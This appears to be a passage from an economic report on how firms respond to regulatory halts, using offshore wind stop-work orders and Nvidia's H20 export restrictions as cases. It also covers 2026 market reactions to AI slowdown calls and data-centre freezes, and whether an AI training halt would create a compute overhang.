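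Waiting cost up to $50 million a week, with 11 vessels on standby (McDermott, 2025, *Norwegian energy firm Equinor set to restart N.Y. offshore wind project*). On 9 May Equinor said it would have to abandon the project within days. The government lifted the order on 19 May, after 33 days. Empire Wind's *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit, estimates that the delay cost $200 million, or about $42 million a week.

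The $2.5 billion was a sunk cost, so Equinor only had to compare the cost of waiting with the project's value if it could restart. Suppose that value was $2 billion after subtracting the cost of finishing the work, and cancelling would bring in nothing. Waiting cost $50 million a week, so under the hold-or-sell rule Equinor should wait if it expected the halt to last less than about nine months. If the value was only $1 billion, the limit would be just under five months. Termination fees would make both limits longer.

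A deadline explains a decision to quit within days better than either limit does. The limits would explain it only if Equinor thought the government was very unlikely to relent. Offshore builders book specialised vessels long in advance, and a firm that misses its slot may lose a whole season. After the restart, Equinor said it still hoped to use the 2025 installation season.

In this invented example, a project is worth $1.5 billion if work resumes within four weeks, but only $200 million after that because the vessels will have left. Waiting costs $50 million a week, and the halt has a 10 per cent chance of ending each week. A week of waiting is therefore worth $150 million before the deadline (10 per cent of $1.5 billion), but only $20 million after it. The firm should wait four weeks and then quit, even though the weekly chance of the halt ending has not changed.

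Equinor also had a reason to sound desperate. Its chief executive had met a White House adviser on 6 May and seen no sign of movement, according to Utility Dive, and the company issued its public warning three days later. Equinor never sued over this order, although E&E News' *How Trump pushed Empire Wind to the brink of collapse* quotes an observer who considered the legal case very strong. It relied on politicians instead, and when the order was lifted it thanked President Trump, New York's governor, members of Congress, trade unions and two Norwegian ministers. Offshore Engineer's *Equinor Takes $955M Impairment Hit on US Offshore Wind Farm* describes a compromise with New York that could also revive plans for a gas pipeline.

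The government gave way before Equinor had to act on its warning, so outsiders cannot tell how close the company was to cancelling. Its accounts suggest it was closer than the $2.5 billion book value implies, because in the next quarter it wrote down the value of Empire Wind and the port terminal by $763 million. It attributed the loss to tariffs and to rule changes that hurt its plans for later wind farms, rather than to the cost of the stoppage.

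BOEM issued the second order on 22 December 2025, stopping five wind projects for at least 90 days on national security grounds. Empire Wind was by then more than 60 per cent complete, and Equinor had invested over $4 billion. This time the company went to court, arguing in its complaint that a 90-day delay would probably lead to cancellation and that the order had cut the project off from its construction loan.

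Equinor told the court that the project faced "likely termination" unless work resumed by 16 January, according to Syracuse Law Review's *Empire Wind Back on Track*. The Maritime Executive attributes the close deadline to a heavy-lift vessel that had arrived to install the top section of the offshore substation and could not stay. Equinor said storing the section for later would be difficult or impossible. A judge allowed work to resume on 15 January.

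Empire Wind was about twice as complete as it had been in April. In Majd and Pindyck's model, that would have made Equinor more willing to continue, yet the company reported a deadline less than four weeks into the halt. The model assumes that pausing is free, which is clearly wrong for a project that depends on hired ships.

Schuler (2026) reported in *U.S. Shipbuilding Delays Push Empire Wind's First Power Into 2027* that the project has since slipped again, this time because American-built support vessels are late. It should now deliver its first power in the first half of 2027.

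### Revolution Wind had longer to wait

Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, belongs to the Danish company Ørsted and a partner. The federal Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) stopped work on it on 22 August 2025, when 45 of its 65 turbines were up and the project was about 80 per cent finished. The two-page order mentioned national security but gave no specifics, according to Connecticut Public's *Revolution Wind developer sues Trump administration over stop-work order* (2025). The owners sued within two weeks and resumed work a month after the order. Bloomberg Government's *Orsted Venture Wins Court Ruling to Restart Wind Farm Work* reports that they had spent or committed about $5 billion and would lose more than $1 billion in breakaway costs if they had to cancel.

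The December order stopped Revolution Wind again, costing at least $1.44 million a day, according to ESG Dive. That is about $10 million a week, a fifth of the weekly cost Equinor had reported for its first stoppage. A judge let work resume on 12 January 2026. ENR reported that the project was 87 per cent complete by then, and Ørsted said it would restart immediately. Offshore Engineer's *All 65 Turbines Installed at US Revolution Wind Offshore Wind Farm* (2026) reports that all the turbines were in place by September, with full power due by the end of the year.

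Like severance pay, the breakaway costs act as a negative resale value. Under the hold-or-sell rule, with $1 billion of such costs and interest at 10 per cent, the developers should wait through an expected halt of more than two years, even if the finished wind farm would only just earn back the remaining cost of building it. If it was worth more, they should wait longer.

The project's lawyers nevertheless told the court that it faced "enterprise-level threats". The calculation leaves out loan conditions and vessel bookings, which may have put the project in danger. But lawyers seeking an urgent court order have to show that their client will suffer harm that money cannot repair later. Court papers are therefore a good source for a firm's daily spending, but not for when it would have quit.

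### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers, keeping its performance within earlier US export limits. On 9 April 2025, the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Five days later, the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia could still make the chip and sell it in many other countries, but it had lost access to the intended market.

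Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and for supplies it had promised to buy. The final charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could use some of the materials in other products. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one.

Although Nvidia took an accounting charge for the lost value of its H20 chips, it kept a large stock of them. It gave up the means of making more. The technology news site The Information reported that Nvidia had cancelled customers' orders and the manufacturing capacity it had booked at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that TSMC had switched the production lines to other chips and that making new H20s from scratch could take nine months.

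The hold-or-sell rule supports both decisions. Other AI chips were in short supply, so a production slot was worth about as much to Nvidia for another design as it would have been for the H20. Nvidia had almost nothing to gain by keeping the slot for a product it could not sell in its main market.

A finished H20 had fewer alternative uses. Suppose, with invented prices, that one would sell for $12,000 in China and $6,000 elsewhere, loses 30 per cent of its value a year and costs $100 a year to store. At 10 per cent interest, Nvidia should keep the chip if it expects the restriction to last less than 2.4 years. Nvidia found one large buyer outside China for about $650 million of H20s, and the sale let it reverse $180 million of the charge.

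Huang lobbied in person and met President Trump. Days later, on 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. The government began issuing them in August, and officials said they expected 15 per cent of the revenue. In the meantime, Nvidia had reportedly ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC.

Chinese officials then questioned the security of the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it, and by late August Nvidia was telling suppliers to stop work on the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the restriction began.

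Nvidia thus needed two governments to agree, but acted as if the first agreement were enough. The delay may also have lowered the chip's resumption value, since Chinese customers had a strong reason to try local suppliers such as Huawei. An AI company that stopped serving customers during a strict halt would run the same risk if the halt did not cover all its rivals.

The rules changed again in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had licences for small quantities but no revenue from them, and that it did not know whether China would let the chips in. The policy was still in dispute in late 2026, twenty months after the first notice, and both Amodei and Slotkin were calling for limits on such sales.

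### Holding costs, other uses and lawyers

| | Drilling ban | Empire Wind | Revolution Wind | H20 exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length announced | Six months at most | Until a review ended, then at least 90 days | Until a review ended, then at least 90 days | Indefinite |
| Actual length | 137 days, plus 139 until the first permit | 33 days, then 24 | 31 days, then 21 | 96 days until the US promised licences, but few sales afterwards |
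| Chance of resumption | High, though the date slipped | Unclear until politicians or courts stepped in | Better after the first court win | Depended on two governments |
| Cost of waiting | About $2.4 million a week per idle rig | Up to $50 million a week in the first halt | About $10 million a week in the second halt | A $4.5 billion charge and lost sales |
| Other uses | Drilling abroad at similar rates | Almost none | Almost none | Many for production slots, few for finished chips |
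| What firms did | Mostly held, moved some rigs | Held, lobbied, threatened to cancel, later sued | Held and sued | Kept stock, gave up production slots, lobbied |

The hold-or-sell rule explains firms' decisions best when their assets had other uses. Oil companies kept most rigs in the Gulf while they expected a short ban, and more rigs left as the wait for permits dragged on. Nvidia gave up its production slots, which were valuable for making other products, and kept chips that weren't valuable for other uses. Like a rig, a cluster of AI chips has other uses.

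A half-built data centre is more like a wind farm. Its owner may be paying builders and equipment suppliers to stand by, and a crew that leaves for another project may not be available again for a year. The rule assumes that the resumption value declines smoothly, so it leaves out deadlines such as the date a crew will leave. A firm with a site under construction should list the dates on which it would lose a crew, a crane or a delivery slot, because its best time to cancel is probably just after one of them.

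The rule also treats the chance of resumption as fixed, whereas Equinor, Ørsted and Nvidia all worked to raise it. In the four-week wind farm example, the plan to wait until the deadline is worth about $340 million. If a lawsuit or lobbying campaign doubled the weekly chance of resumption to 20 per cent, the plan would be worth about $740 million. The firm should therefore be willing to spend up to $400 million on lawyers and lobbyists, far more than they are likely to cost. AI companies under a halt would have the same incentive, and those with the highest holding costs would probably push hardest for resumption.

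AI firms might have less success in court. By early February 2026, judges had let all five of the wind projects stopped in December resume, but the government's orders to stop them were legally weak. The judge in the Revolution Wind case noted that the Interior Department had waited a month after receiving a classified report on the risks, and then had not fully explained why the shutdowns were necessary. An AI halt passed by Congress, with its reasons and conditions written into the law, would be much harder to overturn. A firm that estimated its resumption rate from the wind cases would probably be far too optimistic.

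The formal stoppages of drilling and construction each lasted less than five months, whereas some proposed AI halts would last for years. The drilling companies told federal agencies that they could not have kept their rigs and crews in place through a much longer ban.

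## How markets and firms responded to the slowdown calls and building freezes of 2026

Investors have never had to price a binding halt on training, but twice in 2026 they had to guess how milder restrictions would affect AI companies. In September the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development of frontier models, and in November voters in dozens of American towns backed limits on new data centres. AI shares fell both times, but in different patterns.

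### The Monday after Amodei's essay

Amodei published his call for slower development on Saturday 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him over the weekend, so most investors could not react until Monday 14 September.

| Company | Business | Share price on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Soitec | Materials for chips | −12.6% |
| Aixtron | Chip-making equipment | −11.2% |
| SoftBank | Large investor in OpenAI | About −10% |
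| ASML | Machines for chip factories | −7.3% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | More than −6% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.3% |
| AMD | AI chips | −4.4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| Amazon | Cloud computing and retail | Slightly down |

The Asian and Amazon figures come from Sunil's *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. The rest come from *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026) by Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet. Nvidia lost $177 billion of market value that day, while the Nasdaq index, which contains most large American technology companies, fell only 0.6 per cent.

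The index soon made up that loss and reached a record on 6 October. But by 5 November the main index of American chip companies had fallen to its lowest level in more than six months, which put it below its level on the day of the September fall.

Some analysts had expected the September call to do little lasting damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026), published the day before trading began, reported that customers still wanted more chips, energy and computing than suppliers could provide. The research firm Bernstein argued that a slowdown is not a pause and that running existing models now accounts for more AI chip demand than training, according to Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌* (2026).

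Bernstein's argument is stronger for the chip industry than for the companies that train frontier models. Anthropic's research takes up roughly 70 per cent of its computing, so a real halt would leave it with a lot of capacity to redeploy. Chip sales might hardly change if customers took all of it at a good price, but otherwise Anthropic and its rivals would have little reason to order more chips.

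### What an event study can and cannot show

Economists use event studies to measure how a piece of news changed a company's value. They estimate how its share price normally moves with the market, use that to predict the price change on the day of the news, and attribute any difference between the actual and predicted changes to the news.

If Nvidia's shares normally fall by 1.7 per cent when the Nasdaq falls by 1 per cent, the Nasdaq's fall on 14 September would explain about 1 point of Nvidia's 3.4 per cent drop, leaving about 2.4 points attributable to the slowdown call. This probably understates the call's effect, because Nvidia is a large part of the index and the same news also lowered the share prices of other companies in it.

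The 2.4 per cent fall in Nvidia's share price is roughly the rise in the chance of a slowdown multiplied by the share of Nvidia's value that a slowdown would destroy. A 5-point rise in the chance of a slowdown that would halve Nvidia's value would produce about this fall, and so would a 24-point rise in the chance of one that would cut its value by a tenth. Nobody can therefore work out from the share price alone how much investors think a halt would cost.

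Comparing companies helps a little, because if investors revised the chance of a slowdown equally for all of them, differences in how far their shares fell should reflect differences in expected losses. ASML fell about twice as far as Nvidia, while Amazon barely moved. This makes sense, since ASML depends on chip makers expanding their factories, while Amazon owns computing power that it can rent to many kinds of customers. But shares in small suppliers such as Soitec swing more than most on any bad day.

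SoftBank's shares may also have fallen because OpenAI delayed its public offering. Ifeng's *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌* (2026) reported that Altman had said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of safety concerns. As a large investor in OpenAI, SoftBank would lose from that delay even if AI development continued at full speed.

The timing also leaves doubt about whether the essay caused the fall. Yicai's figures imply that Nvidia's shares had already lost about 5 per cent in the four trading days before it. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that week with a public warning about AI, so investors may have started to worry before the essay appeared. Nvidia's shares also move a lot for ordinary reasons. They rose 8.7 per cent on 27 August after the company forecast revenue growth of about 70 per cent for its 2028 financial year. The September fall is therefore weak evidence of how markets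 would respond to a halt, especially as Amodei had asked for something much milder.

### Which places stopped building

The largest freeze began in Texas on 3 August, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and its grid operator to audit every data centre that wanted to connect to the grid, and halted approvals until the audits were complete (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). KUT's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres could face delays, but that the order left out many other projects. Policy watchers quoted in Cobler's *Data center audit lacks specifics* (2026) doubted that the audits would do much to curb growth.

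Texas then suspended environmental permits on 21 September, according to an investor interviewed by Silicon Valley 101 (2026), a Chinese-language technology programme. Neither freeze has a known end date. Another guest, Ethan Xu, who works in the data-centre industry, expects the state legislature to debate new rules between January and May 2027. The rules would take effect that September, and he thinks temporary bans could last until then. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, had made tighter scrutiny of data centres a central promise.

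Most other freezes are local. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November, according to a CNBC count cited in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026). Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before the vote.

Many of the measures are limits rather than complete bans. Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, describes several in Ohio:

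| Ohio town | What voters approved | Project affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbury | Ban on data centres above 25 megawatts | Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus |
| Trenton | Ban | Amazon was already building a 250-megawatt site |
| Hubbard | Ban | The mayor said a proposed 300-megawatt project was dead |
| Perry | Financial guarantees from large developers seeking tax breaks, and noise limits | None named |
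| Grove City | Public vote on any large project | None named |

Estimates of the wider damage vary with what they include. At least 47 large American projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026 up to mid-October, according to data from the firm RegLayer, reported by the Financial Times and cited in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). The bank UBS estimated after the election that about 30 per cent of the US capacity due to open in 2028 could be at risk. Compute Forecast, in *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026), estimates that 46 to 70 gigawatts of planned capacity in seven states faces cancellation or delay beyond 2030, more than half of it in Texas. It considers projects already under construction much safer.

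These totals probably overstate how much building the freezes will prevent. Bernstein thought in October that only about 35 per cent of the planned American pipeline was credible. Developers often apply for power at sites they may never use, because an application is a cheap option to build there. Some of the 300 Texas projects would have failed even if the governor had not acted.

### OpenAI pays to keep its sites

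The day after the midterm elections, OpenAI's executives discussed revising their expected computing capacity for 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). They had announced no cuts, postponements or cancellations. Two days later the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the expansion would go ahead, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* (2026). She was also raising money from investors at the time, which gave her a reason not to announce cuts.

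In between, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of electricity and grid connections for the campuses it owns and operates. It also promised to post financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other electricity customers don't have to pay if it cancels or delays a project. OpenAI told Gioino that it had worked on the pledges for months and was already following them at its sites.

Paying more to avoid a delay can be sensible. Xu estimates that covering power and water costs would add perhaps 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of a data centre, and that a bad outcome, including lost tax breaks, could add 10 to 20 per cent. The data centre in the earlier example, which takes three years to build, is worth $67.4 million if the project starts on time. A one-year delay reduces that to about $61 million, the same loss as an 8 per cent rise in costs. OpenAI should therefore accept a cost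 increase in Xu's lower range if it avoids a freeze of about a year, but one in the upper range only if it avoids a much longer freeze.

The guarantees also make a project harder to reverse, because the company would lose more by cancelling, so it has reason to post them only for sites it is fairly sure it wants. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI has contracted 3.2 gigawatts of power for a site in Georgia, with the first delivery due in 2028, and has let the utility cut up to 1 gigawatt when other customers need it. This flexibility may cost OpenAI less than a guarantee, since it can move some of its computing to other hours.

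Other large companies also kept building. Google announced its first data centre in Wyoming, a $17 billion investment, two days after the election. Bloomberg News reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was considering a larger project in Brazil. ByteDance already had plans there, so this is not clear evidence that an American freeze pushed a project abroad.

### Two explanations for the November fall

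On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent, its worst day since April 2025. Nvidia lost 9 per cent and AMD 17 per cent, while Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 2.2 per cent each. These figures come from a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The $2.5 trillion in the title is the loss for the companies in the Nasdaq 100, while reports of $3 trillion count the whole American stock market.

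CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) gave the most common explanation for the fall in stocks, that the Democrats' victory in Congress could slow data centre construction. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the broker JonesTrading, put more weight on the governorships the party had won.

MacCarthy and Klaus call this a rewriting of history. They blame investors' doubts about whether AI can earn back what companies are spending on it, and cite an October estimate from the research firm Gartner that through 2030 the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The comparison is a bit unfair because it leaves out revenue after 2030, when a data centre finished in 2029 will earn most of its money. It also makes the spending look better than it is by counting revenue rather than profit.

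The dates partly support them. The Nasdaq peaked on 6 October and was nearly 12 per cent lower by the close on 5 November, but more than half of that fall came before that day. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost almost a quarter of its value in one week of October.

Share prices in the two days after the election can help separate the explanations. Fear of building freezes should hurt companies that supply new data centres and spare those that already own plenty of computing power. That is roughly what happened on 4 November, according to *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). The power company Vistra fell 14 per cent and Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, fell 13 per cent. Nvidia fell only 3 per cent, and some of the biggest technology companies rose. The S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, gained 1.6 per cent.

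Regulation explains the bigger fall on 5 November less well, because investors already knew who had won and the selling spread to the large owners of computing power. Some chip companies had also just reported weak earnings. The freezes probably explain most of the first day's losses, and they may have set off the second day's selling among investors already nervous about AI spending. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that market coverage did not establish that the election was the sole cause.

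Neither explanation involves a halt on training. Investors may also have come to think a halt more likely, since the new Congress could pass stricter AI laws, but the causes behind the November prices are even harder to separate than those behind the September ones.

### A freeze on building is not a halt on training

Building freezes and training halts both slow AI progress, but they have opposite effects on the value of a chip. Under a building freeze, fewer new data centres open while customers still want computing, so the owner of a working cluster can charge more. A halt on training takes away the cluster's most valuable use, and its owner has to compete with every other AI company for other customers.

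The table repeats the earlier calculation of what a buyer would pay for an H100 chip. The changes in rent are invented.

| Case | Rent per hour | Yearly fall in rent | Value of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $2.35 | 30% | $21,800 |
| Building freeze raises rents by a fifth | $2.82 | 30% | $29,100 |
| Building freeze slows the fall in rents | $2.35 | 20% | $30,700 |
| Training halt floods the market with computing | $1.00 | 30% | $3,300 |

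These values apply only to chips in a data centre with power. A new chip that can't be installed earns nothing, so a building freeze can raise the rent on installed chips and lower the price of new ones. Nvidia, which sells new chips, therefore has good reason to fear a freeze more than Amazon, which rents out installed ones.

The increase in value also depends on demand. If Gartner is right and the industry is building far more than it can sell, a freeze will mostly stop data centres that would have lost money, and rents may not rise at all. MacCarthy and Klaus think a freeze could protect AI companies from overbuilding. They also expect scarce computing to make frontier training more expensive and push companies towards serving customers. If so, a freeze could slow training without banning it.

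The two restrictions could also arrive together, as they would under proposals from some US senators. Firms would lose the main use of their chips, but a working cluster would be very hard to replace when the halt ended. In the main hold-or-sell example, a resumption value of 180 justifies holding through an expected halt of up to 1.6 years. If the building freeze raised that value to 240 and the resale value stayed at 100, the limit would rise to 2.8 years. A firm with a finished, powered site would have a particularly strong reason to keep it.

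### Credit dried up before the election

Lenders had become more cautious well before November. Worldwide borrowing for AI projects fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. Monthly figures can vary widely because a few companies borrow very large sums, but other evidence points the same way. SB Energy, a SoftBank company that plans to build data centres for OpenAI, has put its share sale on hold. It needs $174 billion and has not yet finished a data centre. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, had raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion it needs.

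In an extreme case, the yearly price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record 12.7 per cent of the amount insured on 5 November. If lenders would recover 40 per cent of their money after a default, that price implies a 19 per cent chance of default each year, or about 65 per cent over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also charge for taking on the risk. CoreWeave's chief executive had called October's market moves irrational, and the company's shares recovered somewhat after it reported earnings in November.

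Higher interest rates alone would not change the hold-or-sell decision for chips much. Some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15 per cent in October. Raising the interest rate in the main example from 10 to 15 per cent lowers the longest expected halt for which holding is worthwhile from 1.6 years to about 1.5, because ageing costs the owner far more than interest does. For a building that keeps its value, the limit falls from 4 years to 3.2.

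Losing access to credit matters much more, because it can force a firm to sell chips that it should keep under the rule. CoreWeave is exposed to this because it signs leases of 15 years or more and rents the capacity out for shorter terms, as Parekh explains. A building freeze would help CoreWeave when its customers' contracts came up for renewal, since they would have few alternatives. During a halt, some customers might leave, and CoreWeave would still owe rent on its leases.

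Companies that depend on investors rather than lenders have a similar problem. Reuters reported that in early November prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares were asking for a lower price and doubted that the sale would happen that month. Some considered $1.5 trillion the high end of the likely valuation, whereas Anthropic had earlier sought $2 trillion. If Anthropic had been relying on share sales to get through a halt, it would have had to sell more of the company to raise the same amount.

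Builders can also lose customers when projects are delayed. Nscale, a British company that builds data centres, has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic, but Anthropic can end it if a large site in West Virginia falls behind schedule. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and planned nearly 500,000. A permit freeze that delayed the site could give Anthropic a free option to leave when Nscale most needed the contract to reassure its lenders.

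## How firms' choices add up to the computing power left after a halt

Selling a chip from one company to another doesn't change how many chips exist. Total computing power after a halt therefore depends more on how many new chips factories make during the halt, and how good those chips are, than on which firms hold and which sell.

### More chips and better chips

Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the figure a year earlier. About 16 million of these were probably running, because chips take a few months to install.

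Computing power grows partly because firms make more chips and partly because chip designs improve. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the chips' combined computing power doubled because the average chip was about a fifth more powerful.

The stock of chips shrinks only if they wear out or get scrapped faster than factories replace them. If 5 per cent of all chips wore out each year, production would have to fall by more than 90 per cent from its 2025 level before the stock began to shrink. Epoch AI points out that the stock would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

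Few owners would scrap a working chip. Suppose an idle H100 has no resale value but would be worth $20,000 to its owner when the halt ended. An owner who rents space for it pays about $2,500 a year and should keep it if they expect the halt to last eight years or less. An owner with an otherwise empty building pays about $200 a year and could wait for decades.

Anthropic and OpenAI rent virtually all their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. If Anthropic gave up a cluster it rents from Amazon, Amazon would still own it.

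Hoarding therefore mainly affects who can restart and how fast. A lab that has kept a working cluster and its engineers might begin training within weeks, while one that has given them up must hire people and outbid the customers who now use the chips.

### When many firms sell at once

In 1992 Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny set out a theory of fire sales, which are forced sales at low prices. When a whole industry is short of money, its used machines go to outsiders, who have less use for them and pay less.

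In 1998, Todd Pulvino found support for the theory in the market for used airliners. Airlines short of money got lower prices than healthier ones and sold more often to buyers outside the industry, especially in downturns.

Falling prices can also stop a wave of selling. In the main hold-or-sell example, a firm that expects a two-year halt values its chips at 89 if it holds them, so it should sell at a market price of 100. Suppose the price is 100 if nobody sells and falls steadily to 50 as more owners sell, reaching 50 if everybody does. Once owners have sold 22 per cent of the chips, the price has fallen to 89, the same as the value of holding, and the remaining owners should hold.

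That works only for owners who can afford to wait. If lenders force the owners of 40 per cent of the chips to sell, the price drops to 80. A company with cash and the same expectations about the halt could pay 80 for chips worth 89 to it, which would stop the price from falling much further. Without such a buyer, outsiders get the chips at whatever price they offer.

A few possible buyers do have money. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has spent very little of the $141 billion it has raised, though it has promised far more than that to its suppliers. The largest cloud companies are profitable, but according to Epoch AI, their spending on AI already takes up most of their operating profits. The most likely forced sellers are smaller cloud companies with heavy debts, such as CoreWeave, so a fire sale would probably start with their chips rather than Google's.

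Other firms' choices also affect what a firm's chips are worth at the restart. If the other firms have all held theirs, computing power is plentiful and a firm that sold can rent what it needs. If most have sold their capacity to customers on long contracts, the few clusters still available for training are very valuable. So a firm that expects its rivals to sell has an extra reason to hold.

### How much of the demand comes from training

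A halt lowers chip production only if customers' demand for existing models doesn't replace the lost demand from training. The most important number is therefore the share of chips used for work the halt would stop.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading labs used at the end of 2025. The central estimates are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for SpaceX's. They add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the chips then running.

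OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers that year, which puts research at 60 per cent of the two combined. If research took a similar share at the other three labs, frontier research used about a fifth of the world's running AI chips.

Market researchers get higher figures. The Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts training at 41 per cent of 2025 spending on managed AI infrastructure. Activant Capital, an investment firm, says inference takes about two-thirds of AI computing, which leaves about a third for everything else. These figures probably include a lot of training that a halt would allow, such as a bank adapting a small model to its own documents.

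A ban on only the largest training runs would free very few chips directly. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the runs that produced released models took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The share was 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Such runs would account for only 2 to 5 per cent of the chips in operation worldwide. More chips would become available later, because firms would have less reason to run experiments for models that nobody was allowed to train.

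The leading labs' share of new chips is probably larger than their share of existing ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest of the industry. Frontier research takes perhaps 30 per cent of new chips.

The number of new chips customers need in the first year of a halt is

g(1 − q)P − F,

where P is the number made in the previous year and q is the share of them that went to frontier research. Customers' purchases grow by a factor of g, and F is the number of existing chips that the halt frees for them. Extending Epoch AI's figures to the end of 2026 gives a stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents, with about 30 million of them made that year. The table shows orders for new chips, in millions of H100-equivalents.

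| Work the halt stops | Customers take as many chips as last year | Twice as many | 2.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs only (q = 5%, F = 2 million) | 27 | 55 | 69 |
| All frontier research (q = 30%, F = 12 million) | 9 | 30 | 41 |
| The same, if research were twice as large (q = 60%, F = 24 million) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In the middle row, orders drop by 70 per cent if customers' needs stay flat, but they don't drop if those needs double. In the bottom row, customers could double their computing without buying any new chips. If the leading labs keep outgrowing the rest of the industry, a halt in 2029 would do much more damage to chip makers than one in 2026.

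Recent growth suggests that customers could take up the freed chips. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that frontier labs were worried in the spring that they had bought too little computing power.

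But much of that demand came from models getting better, which would stop during a halt. Kahn also notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Each chip is also serving more customers. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so customers could get much more work done without more chips. A report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, but nobody knows whether there is paying work for that many.

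The rules of the halt could support demand. Lifland and colleagues propose, as one option, a temporary pause in which companies must either use all their computing to serve outside customers or leave it idle. IFP, an American think tank, suggests moving computing and staff from risky research to inference and new applications. Both plans would tend to keep chip factories busy.

### Would progress jump when the halt ended?

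People who fear an overhang assume that chips would keep improving while training is halted. When the halt ended, labs could immediately train much larger models, and safety researchers would have less time to study each generation than if progress had been steady.

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He was looking for a trend that caught up quickly after an outside event interrupted it. He found one rough match, the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts on the record, and progress was slow until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke it. The record then rose very fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend.

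Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and students lose interest in a banned field. A ban on a technology also reduces demand for the inputs it runs on, so those inputs improve more slowly too.

The search is weaker evidence than it sounds, because governments have rarely banned a technology and then fully lifted the ban. The record cars also fit the theory quite well, since they accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines and so engines kept improving without them. AI training accounts for a much larger share of the demand for AI chips, but running existing models accounts for even more. A commenter at AI Impacts adds that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing, which keeps getting cheaper.

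Other critics of the overhang argument say a halt would slow everything AI progress needs. Firms would spend less on chip research, factories and power, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the work of catching up after a halt also has to happen in sequence, so extra chips would not speed it up much.

Defenders of the argument reply that this describes a ban on all AI research. If only the largest training runs were limited, most of the demand for chips would remain, and programmers would keep getting more out of existing models. The first row of the table supports them. The critics are closer to the truth about a strict halt that also restricts the use of existing models.

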